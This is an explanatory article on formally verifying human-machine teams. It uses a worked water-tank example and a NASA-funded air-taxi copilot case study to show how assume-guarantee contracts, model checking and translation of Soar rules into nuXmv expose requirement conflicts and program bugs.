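# Verifying an increasingly autonomous system that works with a human operator: from safety requirements to formal proof

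## What the method proves, and the ideas it needs

An increasingly autonomous system (IAS) is a machine that performs more functions without human action than the machines in use today, while a person still has a role in the task. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) placed such systems on a spectrum that runs from today's autopilots towards aircraft that need no pilot. The term comes from aviation, but it also fits a car that steers itself while a driver supervises. To show that the person and the machine stay safe together, engineers can use formal verification, in which they write a precise model of the system and prove mathematically that the model satisfies a precise statement.

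Moving a task from a person to a machine removes some human errors and creates new ways to fail. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, studied airliner cockpits in which a machine takes over the work of one of the two pilots. The remaining pilot's understanding of the aircraft's state can drift from the state the machine has computed. A pilot who mostly supervises pays less attention, relies too much on the automation and may lose track of which mode it is in. When too many sensors disagree, an ordinary autopilot disconnects and the crew takes over, but the new kind of system can't count on this because a lone pilot may be busy fighting a cockpit fire. Checking the person or the machine alone can miss these failures, because they arise from the interaction between the two. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured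 Autonomy*, also warned that coordination between a system and its operator may add sources of failure. The analysis should therefore cover the human-machine team, which is the operator and the machine treated as one system with a shared task.

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) described a four-phase method and tried it on a copilot agent for an air taxi. In the requirements phase, engineers work through scenarios to derive requirements, which are statements of what a component must or must never do. (Other projects start from a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm.) In the design phase, they model the operator and machine together and prove that the team is safe if each member behaves as stated. They write the program in the third phase, and in the fourth they test it in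 simulation and prove that it behaves as stated.

### Two proofs, and what neither one covers

The design-phase proof has this form:

**If O and E and M hold, then T holds.**

O is the operator assumption, which covers what the person will do and how fast. E stands for the environment assumptions, such as how the sensors behave. M stands for the machine's guarantees. T is the team property, the safety statement about operator and machine together.

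The last phase separately proves that the program satisfies M, given suitable assumptions about its inputs. With both proofs, an engineer no longer has to take M on trust, but still has to assume O and E. Improving the proof about the program does not make O any more likely to be true.

Both results are conditional. If O includes the assumption that every pilot answers a certain warning, and a pilot ignores it, the theorem is still correct but doesn't apply to that flight. When Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) dropped such an assumption from a later model of the copilot, two of the model's team properties no longer held (*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*).

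Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed this pattern for software in general during the 1990s, before the air-taxi work, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises their definitions. A requirement describes the world as the customer would like it to be. A domain assumption describes the world as it is with or without the machine. A specification describes what the machine should do, in terms that someone can build. The operator assumption does not fit neatly into these categories. "The pilot answers every alert" is worded like a requirement, and a modelling tool will store it next to the machine's requirements, but in the argument it serves as a domain assumption because it is a claim about how people actually behave. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the operator's "requirements" in quotation marks for this reason, and concede that nobody can place requirements on a human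 as such.

### Contracts and statements about time

A contract pairs a component's assumptions about its inputs with the guarantees it gives about its outputs. Assume-guarantee reasoning proves a property of a whole system from its components' contracts, without examining their internals. The proof must show that each component's assumptions follow from the assumptions on the whole system and the other components' guarantees, and that the guarantees together imply the property.

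Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, describe how a tool called AGREE does this for aircraft software. If A is a component's assumption and G its guarantee, the contract reads

**H(A) → G**

where H means "has held at every step up to and including now". A component therefore owes its guarantee only while its assumptions have never failed.

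This kind of reasoning can be circular. Suppose two components feed each other, and each assumes that its input is positive and guarantees that its output is positive. Each contract then justifies the other, but nothing shows that either signal is positive. AGREE avoids this circularity by putting the components in a fixed order. To justify a component's assumptions at the current step, the tool may use the current guarantees of components earlier in the order, but only the guarantees from previous steps for all other components.

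This approach is fast. The aircraft in that study had four cross-checking flight computers, and on a laptop AGREE proved the contract of the whole flight control system in 7 seconds and the contract shared by the four computers in 115 seconds. However, AGREE assumes that the contracts at the lowest level of the model are true. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) stresses that engineers must check the components at that level outside the tool. The second proof does this for software components, but a human operator has no program to check.

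Many contracts concern time, and temporal logic is a formal language for statements about it. "Always p" means that p holds at every step, "eventually p" means that it holds now or at some later step, "next p" means that it holds at the following step, and "previously p" means that it held at the step before. These temporal operators can be combined, as in "always, if there is an alarm, then eventually there is an answer". This statement sets no deadline, so a human operator who answers after a week satisfies it. If a safety argument depends on how quickly a person responds, the statement must limit the number of steps before the answer.

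### A worked example: the tank and the valve

In an invented example, a pump fills a tank through an inlet valve. When the water reaches a threshold mark, a machine warns the operator, who closes the valve. Time runs in steps.

- *Environment assumptions:* while the pump runs and the valve is open, the water rises one unit per step. With the valve closed it stays where it is. The tank overflows when the water stands 5 units above the mark, which is 5 steps after it reached the mark if nobody closes the valve.
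- *Machine's guarantee:* the warning comes on within 1 step of the water reaching the mark, and stays on.
- *Operator assumption:* the operator closes the valve within 3 steps of the warning, and leaves it closed.
- *Team property:* always, the tank is not overflowing.

The proof starts at the step when the water reaches the mark, called step 0. The warning comes on by step 1, and the operator closes the valve by step 1 + 3 = 4. The water therefore rises for at most 4 steps and stops at most 4 units above the mark. An overflow takes 5 units, so the tank never overflows.

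Model checking would reach the same answer by automatically searching the model's possible behaviours for one that violates the property. Here the warning can come at step 0 or 1, and the operator can take 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps, so there are eight combinations, none of which leads to an overflow. Realistic models have far too many behaviours to list, so the tools encode sets of them as logical formulas and pass these to a solver.

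Theorem proving means constructing a logical proof that a computer checks inference by inference. In the tank example, the proof would use an inequality. If the warning takes at most *m* steps, the operator takes at most *d*, and the overflow comes *k* steps after the water reaches the mark, then the tank is safe whenever *m* + *d* < *k*. One proof covers every value of the three numbers, and the same reasoning works for water that rises continuously instead of in steps. Theorem proving usually takes more human effort than model checking, but the computer's check is worth having because it can expose errors in hand-written proofs. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) reports that when researchers redid one set of hand-written proofs in the proof assistant Coq, they found errors, though none that made the algorithms wrong.

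Now let the operator take 5 steps after the warning. The property fails, and the model checker returns a counterexample, a concrete sequence of steps in which it fails:

| Step | Water above the mark | Warning | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | open |
| 1 | 1 | on | open |
| 2 | 2 | on | open |
| 3 | 3 | on | open |
| 4 | 4 | on | open |
| 5 | 5 (overflow) | on | open |
| 6 | overflow has already happened | on | closed |

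The machine meets its guarantee on every line of this table. A proof about its program would be the same for the fast operator and the slow one. A better program would not help much, because even a warning at step 0 leaves the valve open until step 5. The engineers could accommodate the slow operator by letting the machine close the valve, or by lowering the mark by 2 units, so that *k* becomes 7 and 1 + 5 < 7.

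### When the premises contradict each other

Pumping against a closed valve can damage a pump, so suppose a colleague gives the original, faster operator one more rule: never close the valve while the pump is running. If the pump never stops, the operator must have closed the valve by step 4 and must also have left it open. No behaviour satisfies both rules, so no permitted behaviour in the model reaches step 4. The model checker searches the permitted behaviours for an overflow, finds none, and reports the team property as proved. For the same reason, it would also report as proved that the tank is empty at step 5.

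The software has no bug. A statement "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so if A can never be true, the statement holds for any B. We can also derive any statement from a contradiction step by step. From "the valve is closed", we can infer "the valve is closed or the tank is on fire". If we add "the valve is not closed", it follows that the tank is on fire. Nobody can implement a contradictory specification, but any statement can be proved from it. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) points out that no automatic method can detect every such contradiction.

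In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) used AI models to translate a reference work on mathematical functions into the proof language Lean. An AI judge accepted one translated theorem as faithful to the original, but a later review of the proof found that two of the theorem's hypotheses contradicted each other. Their tool now replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary symbol and tries the old proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

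An obvious safeguard is to check consistency, meaning that at least one behaviour satisfies every requirement. The tank rules would pass this check because they conflict only while the pump is running. Realisability is a stronger condition, meaning that a component could meet all its requirements at once, whatever inputs it receives within its assumptions. Backes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a component that receives a whole number and must output a whole number half as large. The contract is consistent because an input of 2 has a permissible output, but nobody can build the component because an input of 3 has none.

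*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) reports a classroom exercise that showed the difference. Six teams of graduate students specified the control software of a microwave oven and had to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven from the requirements on its parts. All six succeeded, but only one team had written requirements for the parts that could be implemented. Another team required the remaining cooking time to fall while the oven is cooking, and also to stay the same while the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a button, which is impossible when both conditions hold. AGREE's consistency check missed this conflict. Gacek and colleagues add that the wish to complete a proof can lead engineers to adjust a component's requirements until nobody can build the component.

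Engineers, not only students, miss conflicts between requirements. In the flight control system with four computers, one requirement set a signal's gain to 0 when an actuator command had failed, and another set it to 1 when a local data link had failed. If both failures occurred, the gain had to be both 0 and 1. The engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalised them all missed this conflict. AGREE's new realisability check found it, and the fix was to state which requirement takes precedence. The check can, in principle, reject a contract that someone could implement, and it timed out on 2 of the 20 component models in the case studies.

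Vacuity is a problem related to contradiction but milder. A property holds vacuously when its condition never arises. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example "Every request is eventually acknowledged", which is true of any system that never issues a request. In the tank model, if the machine never warned, the operator assumption would hold even for an operator who was asleep. Commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

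### Verification and validation

An operator contract is realisable if some conceivable operator could satisfy it. Checking whether the people who will sit at the controls satisfy it is part of validation, which also covers whether the requirements and other assumptions are the right ones. Verification is checking whether a system meets its requirements. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites the software engineer Barry Boehm's informal description of verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. Both proofs in the method are verification, while checking whether O and E are true is validation.

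E can fail without any human error. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives the example of an airliner that should allow reverse thrust only when it is moving along the runway. Software cannot sense that directly, so a designer might make reverse thrust depend on whether the wheels are turning, assuming that they turn exactly when the aircraft is moving along the runway. In 1993 a Lufthansa jet touched down very lightly on a wet runway at Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. The accident had other causes too, but a proof that the software met such a specification would not have removed this one.

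Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest two ways to support the operator assumption. Engineers can put real people in a simulator and see whether they behave as modelled. They can also make the interface enforce part of the assumption, for instance by greying out the "abort landing" button whenever the aircraft is not landing. An interface can block actions the operator must not take, but it cannot make anyone answer a warning within 3 steps, so the evidence for assumptions about speed has to come from observing people.

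## An air-taxi copilot and a faulty position sensor: from scenario to a proof about the team

The four-phase method came out of a research project called Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS). NASA paid for it, and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace carried it out with the Florida Institute of Technology and the AI company Soar Technology. The project ran from February 2021 to March 2023, according to *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues. NASA commissioned it alongside two others on new ways of dividing work between people and machines in aircraft.

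The test case was an air taxi that carries passengers between the countryside and a city centre. The project used the AgustaWestland AW609, a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. One person flies it with a software copilot. Neogi and colleagues add that the project assumed an airline transport pilot with a rating for this class of aircraft. Its assumptions about the pilot's behaviour therefore concern a trained professional and would need new evidence for an air taxi with simplified controls and a less experienced pilot.

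### Two scenarios

In the unreliable-sensor scenario, the aircraft flies among tall buildings, which make its GPS position less reliable. It can also work out its position from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's motion. The copilot detects that the GPS position differs from the other two, works out the position without GPS, and reports both facts to the pilot. The pilot either accepts that the GPS is unreliable or rejects the copilot's interpretation.

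In the aborted-landing scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot sees it and calls off the landing, which brings up a checklist for rerouting. The copilot then repeats its warning about the GPS, calculates routes to other landing sites, and presents the best one with its reasoning. The pilot acknowledges the correct position and either takes the suggestion or asks for alternatives and picks one.

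| | Unreliable sensor | Aborted landing |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects the problem | Copilot | Pilot |
| What the copilot advises | Stop relying on GPS; here is the correct position | Land at this other site, by this route, for these reasons |
| What the pilot decides | Whether the GPS is unreliable | Whether to abort, and where to land instead |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose the two scenarios so that the copilot detects the trouble first in one and the pilot detects it first in the other. They drew on research articles about urban air travel and on discussions with a specialist in human-machine teams, and they describe no systematic search for hazards. This limits all the later analysis, because a proof about a model covers only the events that someone thought to include. Neogi and colleagues report that a team at Iowa State University met the same problem in one of the other two NASA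 projects. The team concluded that nobody can trust an analysis of a model as assurance of safety if designers leave a safety-critical scenario out of the model.

### Requirements from crew training

The project drew on crew resource management (CRM), the teamwork training that airlines give their pilots, to turn scenarios into requirements. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, trace CRM to the 1970s, when aircraft had become so reliable that most new accidents came from crew mistakes. One airliner ran out of fuel, and another crashed while a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted its crew. Airlines responded by training crews to share information, check one another's actions and speak up. US regulations now require airlines to give this training to pilots and flight attendants, according to *Crew Resource Management Training* (2001),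 guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues built two pieces of CRM into the copilot. The first is that the copilot must wait for the pilot to acknowledge an alert. Some CRM courses teach that communication has not occurred until one person has sent a message, another has received it, and the sender has received feedback. The second is the role of pilot in command, who listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision. In this team the human always holds that role.

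The case for using CRM here is that it made airline flying safer and that, in one survey the paper cites, most pilots agreed that automation should follow CRM rules. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a requirement, but they aren't evidence that the requirement makes a team of one person and one machine safer. Neogi and colleagues caution that lessons from human crews won't fully transfer to human-machine teams, citing earlier research on teams.

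We can follow one rule all the way from the training to the logic:

1. *Training principle.* The pilot in command has the final say.
2. *Interface.* The copilot can detect an unreliable sensor, so it has to show the pilot information about that sensor and receive the pilot's decision on whether to go on using it. The interface needs a message in one direction and an answer in the other.
3. *Requirement in English.* If the pilot rejects an alert about the active sensor, meaning the one the aircraft is currently using, then the copilot must leave that sensor active.
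4. *Formal statement.* Always, if sensor *s* was active at the previous step and the pilot's answer about *s* is now Disagree, then *s* is still active.

The formal statement covers only one decision about one kind of alert, not every decision in the cockpit as "the final say" does. The formal statement is also much easier to check, because anyone can look at a sequence of steps and tell whether the copilot broke it.

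### The team model

The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standard language for describing embedded systems such as avionics. The project used it to list the components of the team and the connections between them. AGREE, the contract tool described earlier, lets engineers attach a contract to each component in an AADL model. It then translates the model into the language Lustre and passes the result to a model checker and a solver.

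The top layer of the air-taxi model contains the pilot, the copilot, the three position sensors, and a weight-on-wheels sensor, which shows when the aircraft has landed and it is too late to abort. In the diagram, the pilot is a box like the others, with the copilot's reports as input and answers as output. For each sensor, the pilot can agree, disagree, or give no answer, which Ganeriwala and colleagues call Neutral in their later model.

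The contract for the pilot includes this guarantee about GPS, with matching ones for lidar and the IMU:

**previously (the copilot reports GPS unreliable) ⇔ the pilot answers Agree or Disagree about GPS**

The double arrow means that the pilot answers if there was an alert at the previous step, and only then. The contract treats the first step as having no earlier alert. While an alert stays on, the pilot must answer at every step but may change the answer, which does not have to be right. Because the guarantee is stated in steps rather than seconds, anyone testing it on a real pilot must first decide how long a step lasts.

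The copilot needs three rules. The first defines a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is within set horizontal and vertical limits of the position reported by at least one other sensor. These limits depend on the aircraft's height above the ground.

Another rule determines when the active sensor changes. At each step the copilot has an active sensor and may also recommend one to use next. If the copilot recommended a sensor at the previous step and the pilot now agrees that the active one is unreliable, the recommended sensor becomes active. Otherwise, the active sensor stays the same.

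Bhattacharyya and colleagues print the change rule in full, but not the rule for choosing the recommended sensor. They mention only that the model checks that a new sensor is reliable before any change. The hand proof below assumes that the copilot recommends the active sensor if it is reliable, and otherwise recommends another reliable sensor if there is one.

The table shows how the rules apply when GPS fails at step 1 while lidar and the IMU keep working. The last two rows are alternatives.

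| Step | GPS | Recommended | Pilot's answer about GPS | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reliable | GPS | none | GPS |
| 1 | unreliable | lidar | none | GPS |
| 2, if the pilot agrees | unreliable | lidar | Agree | lidar |
| 2, if the pilot disagrees | unreliable | lidar | Disagree | GPS |

The pilot's silence at step 1 is correct under the contract, because the alert first appears at that step. The delay also prevents circular reasoning between the two contracts, because the copilot's choice at step 2 depends on the pilot's answer at step 2, which depends on the alert from step 1.

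### What a guarantee on a pilot amounts to

The proof uses the pilot's and copilot's guarantees in the same way. However, if the copilot breaks its guarantee, the program has a bug that someone can fix, while if the pilot does, the engineers have wrongly predicted how a person would behave.

Aviation already relies on such predictions. Neogi and colleagues explain that under the industry's safety assessment standard, analysts must describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure, and a separate human factors team does the analysis behind those descriptions. Writing the prediction as a contract makes it precise enough that people can use it in a proof and notice if it is doubtful.

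The greyed-out button mentioned earlier supports a different guarantee, that the pilot commands an aborted landing only during the landing phase. Engineers no longer have to predict what the pilot will do outside that phase, but they now rely on the display software and the inputs it uses to determine the phase of flight, including the weight-on-wheels sensor. If that sensor wrongly indicates that the aircraft has landed, the display could grey out the button just when the pilot needs it. The design is usually still worthwhile, because engineers can test a sensor and verify display software far more thoroughly than they can test a pilot.

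The same approach works for only half of the guarantee about alerts. A display that shows the Agree and Disagree buttons only during an alert would prevent answers when there is no alert, but the proof below depends on the other half, that every alert gets an answer.

The project had the equipment to test that half on real pilots. It included the flight simulator X-Plane with a model of the AW609, a screen that shows the positions from all three sensors, and a module that adds an error to the displayed GPS value. An experimenter could add errors at unexpected moments, including when the pilot is busy, and record whether and how quickly the pilot answers. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no figures on how often or how quickly pilots answered.

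It is also unclear what figures would be good enough. Neogi and colleagues write that specialists know crews do not always react to a failure as designers expect, and that specialists may need to study pilots in simulators when past experience doesn't show how they will react. Aircraft manufacturers run such studies under their own internal procedures. The industry has no established document on how to validate these interactions or what justification an assessment needs.

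Training also makes an airline pilot more likely to answer than someone without it. The later edition of the regulator's guidance, FAA (2004), divides CRM training into initial awareness, recurrent practice with feedback, and continual reinforcement, so pilots rehearse good crew communication throughout their careers. However, they practise with human colleagues, who can raise their voice or touch a shoulder if they get no reply. Shively and colleagues leave open what a machine could do instead when its human partner isn't listening.

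### The nine team properties

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine properties of the team and report that AGREE proved them from the contracts. All nine concern the position sensors, and none concerns the aborted landing. In the paper's numbering:

- *Property 1:* the pilot responds to the copilot's alerts about unreliable sensors.
- *Properties 2, 3 and 4:* it never happens that GPS is the only reliable sensor, or lidar the only one, or the IMU the only one.
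- *Property 5:* unless the active sensor becomes unreliable, the copilot recommends keeping it.
- *Property 6:* if the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable and the copilot has recommended another, the recommended sensor becomes active.
- *Property 7:* if the pilot disagrees, the active sensor does not change.
- *Property 8:* an unreliable sensor is active only in three circumstances, which the proof below sets out.
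- *Property 9:* the active sensor is always one of the sensors on board.

The properties differ a good deal in how much we learn from proving them. Property 1 restates the pilot's guarantee, so we learn nothing new about pilots by proving it.

Properties 2 to 4 follow from the definition of "reliable", not from facts about the hardware. If GPS is within the limits of lidar, then lidar is within the same limits of GPS, so a sensor can't be reliable unless another one is too. The number of reliable sensors at any step is therefore zero, two or three.

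Properties 6 and 7 follow directly from the rule for changing sensors. They hold for any pilot, even one who never answers, because each begins with "if the pilot agrees" or "if the pilot disagrees". Property 9 needs a short induction. The aircraft starts out using an onboard sensor, and every later change is to another onboard sensor.

The remaining property, Property 8, is the only one that combines the pilot's guarantee with the copilot's rules to reach a conclusion neither contains alone. Property 8 and Property 1 were the two that failed when Ganeriwala and colleagues let the pilot stay silent.

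### Proving Property 8 by hand

Nobody wants the aircraft to use an unreliable sensor, but the team can't rule it out altogether. Property 8 limits when it can happen. Always, if a sensor is both active and unreliable, then at least one of these is true:

- the pilot disagreed with the copilot's alert about it;
- the sensor became unreliable only at this step;
- no reliable sensor was available at the previous step.

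Suppose that GPS is active and unreliable now, that it was already unreliable at the previous step, and that some reliable sensor was available then. These assumptions rule out two of the three explanations, so the proof has to show that the pilot disagreed.

1. *The copilot's previous recommendation was not GPS.* A reliable sensor was available, so the copilot recommended a reliable one, and GPS was unreliable.
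2. *GPS was already active at the previous step.* Under the change rule, the active sensor is always either the previously active one or the previously recommended one. GPS is active now and the copilot had not recommended it, so it must have been active before.
3. *The pilot's answer now is not Agree.* If the pilot had agreed, the recommended sensor would have become active in place of GPS.
4. *The pilot's answer now is either Agree or Disagree.* **This step uses the pilot's guarantee.** The copilot reported GPS unreliable at the previous step, so the pilot must answer at this one.
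5. *The pilot disagreed.* By line 4 the answer is Agree or Disagree, and line 3 rules out Agree.

The first step has no previous step, so the formal version treats the sensor as reliable before it. The explanation "became unreliable only at this step" then applies, and this case needs no further proof. The same proof works for lidar and the IMU with the names swapped.

Without line 4, the proof can show only that the pilot did not agree, which could mean that the pilot disagreed or gave no answer. The rest of the proof depends on the copilot. Line 1, for example, requires the copilot to recommend only reliable sensors. The project wrote the actual program in Soar, a system for building AI agents, and that program turned out to lack this check.

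### What Property 8 still allows

Suppose the GPS position is badly wrong, the copilot raises a correct alert, and the pilot rejects it at every step until the end of the flight. The aircraft uses the wrong position throughout, yet all nine properties still hold. Property 7 even forbids the copilot from switching sensors.

This follows from giving the pilot the final say. That choice is reasonable because a pilot can look out of the window, and a copilot that overrode the pilot would do so on false alerts as well as true ones. Still, the copilot follows less of CRM than a human first officer would. Shively and colleagues explain that CRM training also covers assertiveness. Junior crew members learn to volunteer information and argue for it persuasively, while staying open to persuasion themselves. Shively and colleagues suggest that designers could agree in advance on when a machine speaks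 up or offers alternatives. In the contracts above, the copilot can keep its alert on, but a rejection does not lead to anything stronger.

The definition of "reliable" causes a different problem, because its rules compare the sensors with one another and never with the aircraft's true position. In an invented example, positions are in metres along a street and the limit for agreement is 10 metres. The aircraft is at 0. GPS puts it at 2, lidar at 80 and the IMU at 84, perhaps because someone set up lidar and the IMU with the same wrong reference point. Lidar and the IMU are 4 metres apart, so both count as reliable. GPS is 78 metres from lidar, the closer of the other two, so it counts as unreliable. The copilot recommends lidar, the pilot trusts the copilot and agrees, and the aircraft switches from a position 2 metres out to one 80 metres out. Nobody has broken a contract, and again all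 nine properties hold.

In that example, a pilot who rejected the alert would have been right. The contracts cannot distinguish this pilot from one who rejects a correct alert, because the difference depends on the aircraft's actual position. The scenario avoids the problem by stipulating that lidar and the IMU are the better sensors. Ganeriwala and colleagues keep that assumption in their later version but acknowledge that both can also be wrong.

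The same definition leaves smaller gaps. If the three sensors read 0, 9 and 18 metres, all of them count as reliable and the pilot gets no alert, although the outer two are 18 metres apart. If they read 0, 50 and 100 metres, none counts as reliable and the copilot has nothing to recommend. The active sensor then stays active even if the pilot agrees that it is unreliable, and Property 8 sets no limit on how long this can last.

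Property 8 also describes only which sensor is in use, not the aircraft's path. Even in the best case, when the alert is correct and the pilot agrees at once, the aircraft uses a wrong position for one step. Whether that matters depends on how large the position error is, how fast the aircraft is flying, how near the buildings are and how long a step lasts. To prove that the aircraft stays clear of the buildings, engineers would have to add its motion to the model and state the pilot's response time in seconds.

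## The same copilot as a program: translating its rules and checking them

The proof about the team assumed the copilot's guarantees. To show that the actual program meets them, Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a translator that turns the program, written in Soar, into a model for the model checker nuXmv. They then checked the model against 50 properties.

### Soar and nuXmv

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building programs whose decision-making resembles human thinking. A Soar program consists of if-then rules and a working memory, which holds what the program currently knows, such as the throttle setting or the pilot's latest answer. As Ganeriwala and colleagues describe it, rules propose actions, called operators, that fit the current situation. Soar compares the proposals and selects one, other rules carry it out, and the cycle starts again.

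The copilot's rules fall into seven groups: initialisation, error detection, unreliable sensor, landing, aborted landing, final touchdown and idling. A separate Java program calculates how far apart the sensors' positions are, finds routes over less populated areas and looks up nearby airports. The Soar rules determine what the copilot does with the results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose Soar partly because its rules are already close to formal logic, which makes them easier to translate.

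nuXmv takes a list of variables, a description of how they change from step to step, and a property to check. Many model checkers require a finite number of possible states, but nuXmv also accepts whole numbers and real numbers of any size. The copilot needs this because a throttle can stand at any value between 0 and 1. The drawback is that no algorithm can settle every property of such models, so a check may never finish.

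### Translating the takeoff rule

One of the copilot's rules proposes the operator "takeoff" if the current task is takeoff, the aircraft is in vertical flight mode, and the throttle is below 0.9. The rule also prints the throttle setting on the screen. The translator handles it as follows.

1. *Variables.* Soar programmers write short symbols for the current state and the operator. The translator expands these and turns each item in memory into a single named variable, so the throttle reading, which sits several levels down in the flight data, becomes `state_io_throttle`. It gives each variable a type (whole number, real number or a list of named values) and a starting value.
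2. *Start and run.* The model has two phases, which imitate Soar's cycle. In the start phase it looks for a rule whose conditions hold, and if there is one it moves to the run phase, where the variables take their new values.
3. *Conditions as cases.* The rule's conditions become one line of a case statement. With the names shortened, it looks like this:

```
next(operator) = case
    phase = run & task = takeoff & mode = vertical & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
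    TRUE : operator;
esac;
```

The last case leaves the operator unchanged in all other situations. The translation omits the instruction to print the throttle setting because it changes no variable.

4. *Priorities.* All the rules that can set the operator share one case statement, and nuXmv uses the first line whose condition holds. The translator therefore puts rules with a priority at the top and the rest at the bottom.

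The translator has only these two levels of priority, while Soar lets programmers rank operators more finely. If a programmer ranks three operators A, B and C in that order and all three apply at once, two of them must share a level, and the order in which the translator happened to write those two decides between them. The model could then choose B where the program would choose A. Bhattacharyya and colleagues define the translation precisely but do not prove that the model always behaves like the program.

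### Fifty queries

The project ran 24 queries for the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Kind of query | Example |
|---|---|
| Reachability | Eventually, the altitude is above 10,000 |
| Invariant | The throttle never exceeds 1.0 |
| Normal operation | If the throttle is below 1.00, the flight mode is horizontal |
| Abnormal situation | If a counter for the switch to lidar is at most 5, lidar is the sensor in use |
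| Response to an event | Always, if the copilot selects the operator for excessive GPS error, it eventually marks the sensor as unreliable |

The queries for the unreliable sensor took between 6 and 67 execution steps, and those for the aborted landing took between 44 and 140. These are steps of the model and have no fixed length in seconds.

Some of these properties are weaker than they look. The response property sets no deadline, so a copilot that marked the GPS as unreliable after the aircraft had landed would satisfy it. There is also a problem with one of the general forms that Bhattacharyya and colleagues print for normal operation and abnormal situations:

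**F(X p → q)**

F means "eventually" and X means "next". The whole formula is true if the condition fails at even one step, whatever the copilot does at the others. In the lidar example, the counter only has to go past 5 once. Replacing "eventually" with "always" would presumably give the intended formula. The paper also lists forms with "until" and "since", which don't have this flaw, but if the project ran queries in the form above, we learn very little from their passing.

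### The input template

The copilot reacts to altitude, airspeed and sensor errors, but its rules do not determine how these change. If the model doesn't restrict them, nuXmv checks every possible sequence of values, including absurd ones. When the project ran the checks this way, it got counterexamples in which the throttle was fully open but the altitude stayed at zero, and others in which sensors went wrong and recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault.

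The project therefore added an input template, which restricts the inputs. It used the flight simulator X-Plane to work out how the AW609 behaves, for example how altitude depends on throttle, and included the thresholds above which a sensor counts as being in error.

The template is an environment assumption, part of the E in "if O and E and M hold, then T holds", so the results apply only to flights on which the inputs behave as it describes. A working aircraft climbs when its throttle is fully open, but one with failed engines does not. The other counterexample is not unusual, since tall buildings can distort a GPS position for a few seconds and it can recover as the aircraft moves on. If the template excludes such brief errors, the proofs don't cover how the copilot handles them.

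A template that allows too much is easy to notice because nuXmv returns a counterexample that no aircraft could produce, which wastes an engineer's time. An overly restrictive template is harder to notice because the property passes and engineers have no reason to look again. Engineers who tighten the template each time they meet an implausible counterexample therefore run some risk of removing a real one. They could guard against this by comparing the template with recorded flights, including flights with faults. X-Plane provides weaker evidence because it is itself a model of the aircraft.

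### Nine findings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine errors that they found through formal verification and simulation.

| Type | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Program design | No rule for the pilot's Agree or Disagree, because the Java program was handling the answer |
| Program design | Conditions for throttle below 0.9 and above 0.9, but none for exactly 0.9, so the throttle went above 1.0 |
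| Program design | No response to the pilot's selection after an aborted landing |
| Program design | "Abort landing" stayed switched on after the copilot had dealt with it |
| Program design | No check that the replacement sensor is reliable |
| Translation | The translator included an internal Soar marker that it should have left out |
| Translation | The translator declared some real-valued variables as whole numbers |
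| Machine's requirements | Misplaced parentheses in the rule for choosing the recommended sensor |
| Operator's "requirements" | The pilot's choice of landing site came one step too late |

The model checker nuXmv considers every value, so it can catch errors like the throttle one that testing in simulation can miss. In a simulation, the throttle may jump from 0.89 to 0.91 and never stop at exactly 0.9, so a tester could fly many times without encountering the error.

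Two of the design errors concern the pilot's input. In one, the Java program handled the pilot's answer. The nuXmv checks cover only the Soar rules, so they could not show whether the answer had any effect. The project found a similar problem with the comparison of sensor errors, which the Java program also handled. It moved the comparison into Soar and left only the calculations in Java.

Correcting the error in the operator's "requirements" changed a description of the pilot without changing how any pilot behaves, whereas fixing a bug in the program changes the program itself. If the corrected contract has the pilot choose a landing site as soon as the options appear, the team proof assumes a faster pilot than before. Whether that is realistic depends on how long a step lasts, which the model doesn't specify.

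Delays also caused a problem. After Soar issued a command, the Java program took some time to carry it out. Meanwhile, Soar was still working from the old situation, so it issued the command again. The project fixed this by storing a copy of the command and blocking repeats until it had taken effect.

Nine errors is a good number to find in a small program, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't compare their results with ordinary testing, so we can't tell how many of them a good set of tests would have caught.

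### A variable of the wrong type

The wrongly declared variables caused the most dangerous error on the list. Soar variables have no declared types, so the translator has to infer the types from the values in the rules. It declared the air brake and other variables incorrectly, and from then on the properties that should have failed all passed.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not explain why, but the likely cause is a contradiction like the one in the tank example. Suppose a rule sets the air brake to 0.5 while the model declares it to be a whole number. The model then has no permitted next step, and so no behaviour that could violate a property. If so, nuXmv would have reported as true both that the aircraft lands safely and that it never lands.

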